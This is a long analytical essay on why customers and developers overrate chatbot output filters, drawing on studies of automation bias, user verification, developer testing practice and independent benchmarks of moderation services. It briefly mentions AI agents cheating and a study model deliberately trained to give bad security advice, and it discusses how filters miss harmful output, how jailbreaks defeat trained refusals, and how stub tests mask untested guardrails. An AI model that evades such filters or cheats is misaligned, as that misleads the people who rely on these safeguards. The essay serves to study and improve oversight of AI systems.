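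People often failed to find the problems they expected in the chatbot. Afterwards they considered it more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found any problems. Those who trusted it more at the start were also less likely to flag problems.

For participants who found nothing, some increase in trust is reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a chatbot has a serious problem, and let q be the probability that their questions would expose it. If they find nothing, the chance that it has the problem becomes

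(1 − q) / (2 − q)

An expert with a 90% chance of finding a problem if one exists should, after finding none, lower their estimate that there is one from 50% to 9%. An ordinary user with a 10% chance should lower it only to 47%. Tolsdorf and colleagues conclude that most people are poorly equipped to find problems, so their chance is probably small, and two conversations should hardly have reassured them. An increase in trust is harder to justify among those who did find a problem, unless they had expected something worse. People who simply chatted with the AI for as long might also have come to trust it more, so the increase may have little to do with looking for problems.

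The quality of the service seems to have reassured them. Tolsdorf and colleagues attribute the rise partly to people's reliance on surface cues, especially performance and usefulness, and partly to their tendency to treat answers as deliberate and reasoned. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* lists a professional tone, fast responses and the mere presence of citations among the cues. It also describes how a user might check that a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, yet overlook its social biases. The refusal is good evidence of how the chatbot handles requests about bombs, and perhaps of how well the filter or training behind it works, but it is weak evidence about any other kind of harm.

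In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a smaller study, beginners used ChatGPT to make charts, and seven of them took its ability to follow instructions as evidence that it was trustworthy. Participants' average confidence in the results was 3.73 out of 5. The researchers judged 42 of the charts unusable or less usable, and ChatGPT did not identify a problem with any of them.

### Whether users separate trust from risk

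A year earlier, the group that ran the probing study had surveyed 123 Americans about trust, fairness and risk in AI chatbots (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*). They used factor analysis to find sets of questions that people tend to answer alike. Each set, or factor, may reflect a single underlying opinion.

The researchers found three factors for trust (benevolence, low personal risk and reliability), two for fairness (integrity and politeness) and three for risk (discrimination, misinformation or unhelpful answers, and offensive language). This shows that people distinguish between kinds of risk, but it can't show whether they distinguish risk from trust, because each questionnaire was analysed separately and no factor could include questions from more than one.

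The correlations between factors are more informative.

| | Trust in benevolence | Trust in reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Fair decisions and integrity | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Risk of misinformation or unhelpful answers | −0.57 | −0.63 |
| Risk of discrimination | −0.51 | −0.44 |
| Risk of offensive language | −0.34 | −0.29 |

Trust in chatbots' benevolence and trust in their reliability correlated at 0.65, and each correlated more strongly with perceived fairness. People who trusted chatbots also tended to think them fair, almost as if these were a single opinion. But the questions on offensive language covered insults, threats and encouragement of violence or self-harm, which most filters are supposed to stop, and people's answers to these were only weakly related to how reliable they thought chatbots were.

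People who found chatbots reliable were only slightly more confident that they wouldn't produce threats. This seems to be only weak evidence against the second premise, because nearly everyone considered such output unlikely, with an average of 1.69 on a scale from 1 to 5, which leaves little variation for perceived reliability to explain. People may never have seen a chatbot threaten anybody.

The survey can't be used to compare belief in a chatbot's ability with belief in its good intentions. The trust questionnaire had a section on competence, but the researchers left it out because its questions did not form a coherent factor. The benevolence factor doesn't isolate belief in good intentions either. One of its statements is that chatbots will do their best to help, and a person might agree because they find chatbots helpful.

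Tolsdorf and colleagues also sorted participants into groups with similar opinions. Forty-four "Confident Adopters" saw little risk and had high trust, while 37 "Hesitant Skeptics" saw high risk and had little trust. The remaining 42, the "Cautious Trusters", trusted chatbots about as much as the Confident Adopters but saw more risk. This resembles Myers and Everett's finding that trust can rise without fear falling. People who used chatbots often were more likely to be Confident Adopters, though the survey doesn't show whether using chatbots creates trust or people use them more because they already trust them. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, likewise found more trust among frequent users, but less among those who better understood how language models work.

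A single question about trust can also miss changes in how people treat a chatbot's answers. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants used a tool that warned them about risks while they talked with chatbots. Afterwards, they thought the answers were less consistently correct, but their overall trust fell by only 0.07, which could easily be chance. Of the 32 people whose trust rating had not changed, 19 said they had become more cautious or critical.

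### Developers and the security of AI-written code

Downstream developers know more than customers about how software fails, so one might expect them to distinguish software that works from software that is safe. Research on AI coding assistants partly tests this, because code can work as intended and still let an attacker in.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment, which dates from the first generation of these tools. In it, 47 people, most of them students, were given programming tasks that involved security. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 could not. On four of the five tasks analysed, a smaller share of the assisted group gave secure answers. When the task was to open files only from one permitted folder, 12% of the assisted group and 29% of the control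 group did so securely. Yet on every task, the assisted group on average rated their own answers as more secure than the control group rated theirs.

Some participants took working code as a sign of secure code. One got a correct but insecure answer from the assistant, added a missing line, tested whether the code worked, and submitted it once the tests passed. Another explained, "Yes I trust [the AI], it used library functions." On the folder task, participants who wrote secure code rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 among those who wrote insecure code.

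These numbers come from very few people. Only four assisted participants solved the folder task securely. Perry and colleagues also report that people who wrote insecure encryption code rated its security at 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but only two people in the control group wrote insecure code for that task. Across all tasks, the assistant's effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The finding on confidence is more consistent than the one on security, since it appeared on every task.

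Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) got a partly different result with 44 professional developers in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. All participants knew the researchers would assess security.

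Copilot was plainly competent. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with it, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But nobody's code was fully secure on either task, with or without Copilot. Few developers realised this. After working alone, eight of the 44 disagreed with the statement that they had solved the task securely, and after working with Copilot, three did.

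That difference was not statistically significant, so Mousavi and colleagues did not confirm that an assistant makes people more overconfident. But their sample was too small to rule it out, and the difference was in the same direction as in the earlier experiment. The more important result may be how few people recognised insecure code without an assistant. Researchers who study only AI users may blame the AI for overconfidence those users would have had anyway. Overconfidence about security also predates these tools. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) cites work by Nadi and colleagues, who found that developers struggled with Java's cryptography tools even though they were confident they had chosen the right concepts.

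Mousavi and colleagues also showed that a model can be able to write secure code without doing so by default. Only two developers deliberately mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. When the researchers later reopened the saved conversations and asked it to improve the code according to good security practice, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, a mistake it had been able to avoid all along. It was still much less useful on the Gmail task, where it missed several of the weaknesses even when asked.

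Developers appear less trusting in interviews. According to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), Klemmer and colleagues found that developers mistrust the security of AI's suggestions but rarely find problems in them, perhaps because they overestimate their ability to spot flaws. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, concluded that assistants shift their thinking about security from when they write code to when they review it. These developers do not seem to infer that an assistant is safe because it is capable, though they may trust their own review too much.

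All this research is about the security of the main model's own output. A developer who overrates the security of Copilot's code is misjudging the main model's work, whereas the shop's engineers would have to overrate a separate program.

### The missing experiment on filters

No published experiment appears to have varied a main model's competence and then measured people's trust in its filter. The step from "it is able" to "working safeguards protect it" therefore rests on analogy with OmegaAI, the probed chatbot and the coding assistants. The closest study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), examined how people react to different guardrail responses. Their opinions depended mainly on whether the response met their expectations and how far it seemed to comply, and much less on why the user had asked. But the study examined the wording of the safeguard's response rather than the skill of the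 main model.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give one group an excellent chatbot and another a mediocre one, put the same filter in front of both, and tell everyone that a different company made the filter. Participants would estimate how many of 100 harmful messages the filter would stop. Any difference between the groups' average estimates would be spillover from the chatbot's quality. Little of that spillover would be warranted, since participants would know that another company made the filter. A third group that read about the filter but used no chatbot would show whether the excellent chatbot raised trust in the filter or the mediocre one lowered it.

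The existing studies don't clearly predict the result. A halo effect would raise the estimates of people who had used the excellent chatbot, and so would a belief that only a careful company would choose such a good main model. But if people mainly infer that the chatbot means well, they could trust the product more without changing their opinion of the filter, because a chatbot unwilling to help a thief seems to need less guarding. If they find a more intelligent AI more dangerous, as participants did in four of Myers and Everett's nine studies, they might trust the filter less because they expect the chatbot to get around it.

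## Automation bias and the filter failures that users do not see

Customers who overestimate a chatbot's filter may not correct that impression as they use it. People in many of the experiments described so far learned because they saw the right answer after every trial, but a filter's users get no such feedback. Research on simulated cockpits and breast X-rays also suggests that people often overlook an automated aid's mistakes even when the evidence is in front of them.

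### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the phrase to a study by Mosier and colleagues of pilots in a simulated flight. The term covers two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow an aid's bad advice although better evidence contradicts it, as when a support manager at the shop bans a customer because the filter flagged a harmless joke, even though the whole conversation is open on the screen. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the aid didn't point it out, as when a manager skims past a real threat that the filter didn't flag.

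Complacency is a vaguer term, and Alberdi and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on exactly what it is or how to measure it. Most accounts include contentment, unawareness of danger and a failure to look carefully at the raw information. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

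A customer who is working out whether a refund is correct also has less attention left for anything harmful in the reply.

Calling users "complacent" seems to blame them, often unfairly. Wickens and Dixon argued that people may knowingly depend on an unreliable aid to save effort for other tasks. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. It reduced some readers' errors on some cases but increased other errors, and automation bias could occur even in readers who said they mistrusted the software. An error of omission is therefore evidence of reliance, but not necessarily of trust.

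### The simulated flights

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

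Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions about six. Skitka told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

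The aid still improved performance overall. Students with the aid gave about five more correct responses over all 100 events than those without it. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, students with it responded correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for those without it. Someone who looked only at the total would have missed the new errors that came with the aid.

The aid announced 94% of events, but on average students thought it announced only 81%, so overestimating the aid doesn't explain these errors. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for errors of omission and 0.66 for errors of commission. The 39 students answered the questions afterwards, so the correlations may partly reflect how they explained their own behaviour. Still, the results suggest that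 people can stop watching without believing that the aid is especially good.

Skitka then tried to reduce the errors in a second experiment with 144 students. Giving students a partner, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction and telling students that they must verify all made no difference. Students who had automation bias explained to them followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the explanation had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed. People may need a wrong instruction in front of them to remember the warning. If so, telling customers that filters make mistakes would do little about the failures they do not see, which matter most here.

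### Whether people check a chatbot's answers

Surveys suggest that many people rarely check what a chatbot tells them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on it without checking. These figures are self-reported.

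In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 participants answer six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could click a web search button or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

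Most people did the same thing on all six questions, with 82 opening ordinary, non-AI websites every time and 63 never doing so. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they checked. In the researchers' model, people who were one standard deviation more trusting had more than 90% lower odds of opening a non-AI website. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust at the end, so some people may have trusted the chatbot less because they had checked it and found mistakes.

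Participants also opened non-AI websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Doing so did not make their answers more accurate, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results mislead people. Opening other AI sources helped slightly. A warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and praised the question, did not change how often people checked, but they agreed with its wrong answers more often.

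These participants had a search button in front of them and earned a small bonus for each correct answer, so they probably checked more than people do at home. They could also look up the facts they were checking, such as those about a country's forests, whereas no website shows a customer which harmful replies a shop's filter has let through.

People can check an AI's answers more often when those answers are wrong, if the interface gives them a reason to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing how uncertain a language model was about its answer. With one display, people consulted outside sources more when the model was wrong than when it was right. With another, people were less inclined to check, and one participant said the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. A filter could in principle report its uncertainty too, but a chatbot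 normally looks the same to the user whether the filter was confident or uncertain when it let something through.

### Following advice that seems wrong

People sometimes follow a chatbot even when they suspect it is wrong. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to set up the security of a Windows laptop with a chatbot's help. For the last two of the five tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four letters or running several antivirus programs at once. Participants completed 16 of these 30 tasks (two per person) by following the bad advice.

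One participant had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but followed them, having never set up a firewall. Another opened two risky ports on the chatbot's advice and then wrote that chatbots should not be trusted to help ordinary people secure a computer. Participants resisted more when they knew something about the subject. Most recognised that turning off the automatic screen lock was a bad idea.

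The experiment was small. Participants had no internet access and were instructed to base their decisions on the chatbot's advice, so an employee who could search the web or ask a colleague might have done better. But as in Skitka's results, low trust did not reliably prevent reliance.

People can also defer to an AI on judgements they would easily get right alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images made of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one kind of image. On those images, participants with the AI made errors 32% to 35% of the time, compared with 4% for participants without it.

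Medical training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The AI was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then for 60%, 50% and 0% of the next three sets of ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

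Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer. This was supposed to keep them alert, but in the last block their final answers were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for the other participants. Their first judgements stayed about as accurate throughout, but they abandoned correct ones after seeing the AI's answer. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because the researchers had told them the AI was 96% accurate.

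This is the closest these experiments come to showing that AI assistance leaves vigilance intact, but it isn't a clean test because Schlicker and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI throughout. *Transparent systems, opaque results* provides some further evidence that people don't follow automation blindly. Its participants used an aid that recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right, and they followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations but only 56.6% of its incorrect ones. They were clearly using their own judgement, though they still accepted more than half of the bad advice.

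### What users see of a filter's errors

The doctors could hear each heart for themselves, but a chatbot's users have much less evidence for judging the filter, because harmful replies are rare and the filter's worst mistakes look like normal operation.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 responses, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its output filter has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Then

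harmful responses passed = 0.20 × 1,000 = 200

harmless responses blocked = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

The table shows what this means for a user who gets 100 of the responses.

| Outcome | Number in 1,000,000 | Expected number in 100 | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless response passed | 989,010 | 98.9 | An ordinary reply |
| Harmless response blocked | 9,990 | 1.0 | A notice in place of a useful reply |
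| Harmful response blocked | 800 | 0.08 | A notice |
| Harmful response passed | 200 | 0.02 | Usually, what looks like an ordinary reply |

A user who reads 100 responses can therefore expect to see 0.02 missed items. Together, 50 such users can expect to see one missed item and about 50 false alarms.

Even 0.02 is probably too high an estimate of what users learn, because it assumes that harmful responses reach users at random and that users recognise them. Many go to people who asked for them, and a thief who gets usable advice about card fraud won't report it. Others are hard to recognise. A customer who asks how to clean a kettle and gets dangerous instructions may see only a clear, polite answer. A false alarm, by contrast, interrupts someone who usually knows that the request was harmless and may be annoyed enough to complain.

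The shop's staff can see all the responses, but reading them at random would not help much because only about one in 5,000 of those the filter passed is harmful.

### How false alarms cause distrust

Of the 10,790 responses that the filter blocks, 9,990 (93%) are harmless. People who judge the filter only by what it blocks might conclude that it is useless, although it stops four out of five harmful responses. Users may then move to a product with weaker filtering, and staff may start to approve blocked responses without reading them.

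False alarms can also cause misses by taking up people's time. Alberdi and colleagues describe how readers of breast X-rays have to work out why the software marked each harmless area, which can leave them less time to search the rest of the image. This can happen even if readers don't overtrust the software. If the shop's staff spent a minute on each blocked response, they would need about 180 hours. Only 13 of those hours would go to harmful responses, and none would go to the 200 harmful ones that the filter missed.

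Some users may take a false alarm as a sign that the filter is strict enough to catch everything. This is partly reasonable, because lowering the threshold for flagging text produces more false alarms and fewer misses. But a filter can also produce many false alarms because it is bad at telling harmful text from harmless text, in which case the false alarms are not evidence of a low miss rate.

Complaints about false alarms give the shop a reason to weaken the filter. Suppose it raises the threshold, which cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but raises the miss rate to 50%. The filter now blocks 999 harmless responses instead of 9,990, and lets through 500 harmful ones instead of 200. For someone who reads 100 responses, the expected number of false alarms falls from 1.0 to 0.1, while expected misses rise only from 0.02 to 0.05. Nearly every customer would think the chatbot had improved, and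 so would a shop that judged the filter by customer satisfaction.

### Why a quiet record proves little

Most users never knowingly see a harmful response that the filter missed, and they may take this as a sign that the filter works. The next table shows the probability that a user sees no harmful responses, assuming that 1,000 in every million are harmful before filtering and that the user would recognise each one.

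| Filter | Chance of none in 100 responses | Chance of none in 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 2% of harmful responses | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Misses 20% | 98.0% | 81.9% |
| No filter | 90.5% | 36.8% |

After 100 responses, even a user with no filter would probably have seen nothing wrong. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that the chatbot has the 20% filter or no filter. After 100 responses without an incident, the probability that it has the filter should rise to

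0.980 / (0.980 + 0.905) = 52%

A record of 100 responses without a visible failure is weak evidence that the filter works, because the filter probably had nothing harmful to stop. On average, only one response in 1,000 is harmful. To measure how often the filter misses harmful responses, developers have to deliberately collect many harmful examples.

Users may count quite differently. Take someone who at first expects the filter to do its job 60% of the time, and whose expectation is worth nine earlier observations, as in the example of belief updating given earlier. If this user counts each of the 100 quiet replies as a success, the new expectation is

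(0.60 × 9 + 100) / (9 + 100) = 97%

If customers counted the same experience properly, the figure would end up barely above 60%. It is not yet known whether customers make this mistake, but most of them have only quiet replies to count.

Trust based on a lack of noticed failures can also reinforce itself. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check an AI's answers about a document. People who also got explanations from a language model relied on the answers more than people who had only the document, and were worse at detecting errors. They trusted the AI that had written the answers more, although they trusted the explanations no more than the others trusted the document. The researchers suggest that people accepted more answers and then inferred that the AI was accurate. Similarly, customers who trust a filter have less reason to look for its misses, so they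 find fewer and its record looks better to them. A better way of checking can break this cycle, since people who got relevant passages from the document relied on the AI less.

*The Mirage of Safety* (Abouzahra, 2026) proposes a related "AI Guard-Down Effect" for security decisions, such as whether to open a suspicious message. Under this hypothesis, people treat an AI's interpretation of the message as a sign of safety and stop checking for themselves. The paper presents a theory and planned experiments, but no results yet.

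### Silence and spillover together

Customers who trust a filter because nothing has gone wrong are misreading the filter's own record, which differs from spillover, where they judge it by the main model's. The owner of a smoke alarm with a dead battery can make the same mistake by taking its silence on nights without a fire as a sign that it works, even though no capable system is involved. The filter experiment proposed earlier could separate the two effects if it ran for several weeks and both chatbots had equally few visible failures. A difference in trust between the groups would still come from spillover, while a rise in trust over time in both groups could come from the lack of visible failures.

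Together, the two errors are more persistent than spillover alone. Suppose the chatbot's excellent answers make a customer 70% sure that its filter misses only 2% of harmful responses, and 30% sure that it misses 20%, which is the true rate. After 100 responses with no visible problem, a customer who reasoned perfectly would be 70.4% sure of the better filter, so ordinary use would slightly strengthen the mistake. By contrast, in the experiments where people carried expectations from one AI task to the next, new evidence moved those expectations in the right direction, though too slowly.

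The experiment on laptop security is a small example of how visible success can raise trust in something users cannot judge. When the chatbot gave wrong directions through the Windows menus, participants noticed and trusted it less. When the directions were right, participants who knew little about security became more willing to trust its advice. One raised their trust rating from two to three out of five during a task in which the chatbot told them to disable the screen lock, apparently just because it had correctly told them where to find the setting. The same model gave both the directions and the advice, so this is not evidence about a separate filter. But participants could spot wrong directions more easily than bad advice, much as users can spot a main model's clumsy answers more easily than a filter's misses.

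Improving the main model can also reduce the number of harmful responses that get past the filter, even if the filter doesn't change. If the developers improve the main model's trained refusals so that it writes 100 harmful responses per million instead of 1,000, the same filter passes 20 instead of 200. Customers see even fewer harmful responses and may give the filter some of the credit. The product is safer, but the filter still misses one harmful response in five. If the refusals later failed, for example because a new jailbreak spread, and the main model wrote 10,000 harmful responses per million, the filter would pass 2,000 of them.

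## How developers test filters and guardrails

Customers can't learn a filter's miss rate from ordinary use, but the shop's engineers can measure it by sending the filter messages they know are harmful. If most developers did this, the fourth premise would be false for the people who choose the filters and set their thresholds. Nobody appears to have counted how many developers know their filter's miss rate. The available studies cover how developers test AI products more generally, and they suggest that much of this testing is limited.

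### What downstream developers report

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models that others have trained. They interviewed 16 developers for about an hour each and surveyed 86 more. They also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They recruited 13 of the interviewees by contacting 667 people on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The other three were the researchers' own contacts.

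Eight of the 16 interviewees relied on other companies to follow safe practices, often because they trusted the reputation of the company that supplied the model. Seven filtered the main model's inputs or outputs. One of them ran Llama Guard on the outputs, and another used search patterns to remove private details from them.

Fourteen interviewees tested their models for safety in some way, and ten put together a set of test cases, but the effort varied widely. One collected test documents on sensitive topics from GitHub, picked some questions at random, and checked whether the language model answered safely. Others rewrote American test questions to suit another culture or used transcripts of real customer-support conversations. One interviewee scored answers automatically and sent those with low scores to human reviewers.

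Developers can't learn much about a filter from a few random questions, even if every answer is safe. Most of the questions may be harmless, and a safe answer to a harmful one may come from the main model's training to refuse rather than from the filter.

In the survey, developers rated how often they tested for each of three kinds of concern, from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority). "Low priority" in the table means never or only when necessary.

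| Concern | Average score for testing | Gave testing low priority |
|---|---|---|
| Data, such as private details in training sets | 2.95 | 23% |
| Model behaviour, such as harmful or unreliable output | 3.22 | 16% |
| Misuse by the product's users | 2.94 | 27% |

These scores come from the paper's text. Its chart gives 3.00, 3.24 and 2.98, which fit the paper's overall average of 3.07 better, but the pattern is the same. Developers tested for bad behaviour by the model more often than for the other two concerns, and the difference was moderate and statistically significant. A filter guards against harmful output, which falls under the concern developers test for most, and against people who try to misuse the product, which falls under the one they test for least.

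Gao and colleagues counted malicious use in 28% of the incidents in the database and irresponsible or unintended use in 31%, with some incidents in both groups, and concluded that developers pay misuse too little attention. That may be right, but the database covers everything from chatbots to self-driving cars, relies on voluntary reports, and doesn't show how often the respondents' own products failed. The survey answers probably also make the respondents' testing look better than it is, since a developer who tries five questions before every release can truthfully call the testing regular.

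### Whether reliance on reputation shows spillover

Half of the interviewees relied on the supplier's name, as we would expect if trust in a capable model spreads to the parts around it. We would also expect them to test less, but the interviews don't show that being impressed by a model led anyone to skip a test of the filter. The survey has no figures on reliance, so we can't tell whether the developers who relied on suppliers also tested least. A supplier's name can also be real evidence. For example, it gave some indication of how often AI agents cheat.

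Developers gave Gao and colleagues several reasons for limited testing besides trust in their filters. In the survey, 83% agreed that a shortage of staff made safety work difficult, 74% said the same of a shortage of money and time, and 85% said it of missing benchmarks and measures. One interviewee complained, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." We therefore can't tell from interviews about practice whether developers test little because they trust a filter or because they lack time or test cases. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking developers to estimate their filter's miss rate before measuring it, then checking whether those with better main models give lower estimates.

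The reason a filter goes untested matters less for the fourth premise. People who overrate a filter will keep doing so if nobody tests it, whether testing was skipped because of trust or a tight budget.

### How other teams test

Other studies have also found that informal testing is normal. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products built with language models, at organisations from tiny start-ups to very large companies. Twelve began with "vibe checks", their term for trying the system and forming an impression. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and 15 consulted experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers. Thirteen had tried automated tests, but many found them of little use for their own product.

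Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a sensible response to systems that behave unpredictably. Their argument is persuasive for the quality of the main model's answers, since a designer can tell at once that a story is dull. It is much less persuasive for a filter, because an engineer's impression of a filter depends on the same lack of visible failures that misleads customers. Many of the teams also had test results they couldn't act on, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the search system or the model. A separate filter adds another possible cause.

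A shortage of test sets is part of the problem. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 15 of 20 teams whose AI agents were in use or close to it evaluated them without a set of tasks and expected answers. Some teams in regulated fields had no public data to work with and needed months to collect and label their own. In the accompanying survey, 74% of respondents relied on people to check outputs. Human checking can work well when an expert approves each action before it happens, but no expert checks the shop's refund replies before customers receive them. The teams also said they put quality and correctness ahead of security.

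*AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 companies that sell AI products. About 70% left testing to developers as a side task, and 26% had no explicit criteria for a good result.

Testing can be mostly manual even at large companies. Nahar and colleagues studied Microsoft teams that were adding language models to their products, using 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to a summary by van der Maden and colleagues, those teams spent 77% of their testing effort on manual tests, and only 36% had proper ways of evaluating their products.

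None of these studies covered filters specifically. A team that tests its chatbot's answers casually may still test its filter carefully, perhaps because a legal department insists on it, though this is probably uncommon.

### Tests in public code

Two groups of researchers looked at the tests themselves, which helps because interviewees may misremember or exaggerate. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source projects for building or running AI agents. Of these, 87% had ordinary software tests and 61% had tests related to safety or security. Only eight projects (5%) had tests that used hostile input, such as instructions hidden in a document.

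Safeguards were much more common than hostile tests of them. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer, 137 had an approval or authorisation step. Most safeguards in these projects were permission rules, isolated workspaces and requests for confirmation, rather than filters that judge text. Dai and colleagues point out that a test file shows only that somebody meant to test something, and companies may keep their more serious tests private.

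Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, ran the existing tests of ten popular agents and sampled 700 points where the code branches depending on what the model wrote. The tests tried every possible outcome at only 26% of these points. Policy guards, where a rule decides whether an action may go ahead, had the highest rate, at 15 out of 30.

Xiong and colleagues suggest an explanation that makes this less encouraging than it sounds. A test can replace the guard with a stand-in that always answers "allow" or always answers "block", which makes both outcomes easy to try. At the shop, such a test would confirm that the chatbot withholds a reply whenever the stand-in answers "block". It would pass even if the real filter missed every threat, because it never runs that filter. Engineers still need this test, since a good filter is useless if the program doesn't act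 on its answers. But passing "guardrail" tests could easily reassure a manager who doesn't know the tests used a stand-in.

### What filter makers measure before release

Companies and researchers who build filters usually test them far more thoroughly than the people who install them do. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) measured misses and false alarms separately in each language throughout development, using an outside collection of about 29,000 pairs of prompts and outputs in 17 languages. The developers also designed the training data to stop the filter from treating non-Latin script in itself as a sign of danger.

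*Iris Content Guard* (2026) shows why developers test filters with more than one measure. Its developers compared filters by F1, a score that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are harmful. On harmful requests, their filter scored 88.8% and a DeepSeek model scored 88.5%. They then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests. At that limit, their filter caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%.

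One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on content moderation, chose F1 because coworkers could understand a single number. A team that did the same might regard two filters with the same F1 score as interchangeable.

Developers choose how to test their filters, and they have an interest in the result. *Iris Content Guard* reports that its filter caught more harmful responses than every competitor in all 14 categories of harm. The large AI labs also test before release and publish some of their results in system cards. In either case, the developer's test can't include the customers, policy or main model of the shop that uses the filter.

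### What independent evaluations find

Independent tests show how much a developer can miss by trusting a filter without testing it. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services that detect hateful text. They ran the tests in 2024, so the services have probably changed since. The table compares results on two sets of text, each about half hateful and half harmless. The first contains long comments, and its hateful language is open. The second contains real posts, and the hatred in them is mostly implied.

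| Service | Open hatred missed | False alarms | Implied hatred missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 58% | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28% | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective API | 21% | 3% | 55% | 22% |

A company's reputation would have been a poor guide to the accuracy of its service. The five services come from four large, technically strong companies (Perspective API is made by Jigsaw, which belongs to Google), but error rates differed widely, even between Google's two services. Google's main models were hardly worse than Amazon's, yet one of the services it sold flagged more than half of the harmless comments in the first set.

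The averages also hide how much performance varies with the group being discussed. In a third dataset, 200 of 400 texts about Jewish people were hateful, but Google's service flagged 385. A platform that removed everything flagged at that setting would have removed at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts. All the services tended to miss implied hatred, especially of LGBTQIA+ people, and to flag posts that argued against hatred.

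Filters that developers can download and run themselves do not reliably do better. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Both raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose language models doing the same job, whose false alarm rate averaged 33%. But *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 filters, found that the ShieldGemma models blocked safe content much more often than they missed harmful content. The two tests used different texts and different definitions of harm, so both results could be right, and a developer who read only one might correct for the wrong error.

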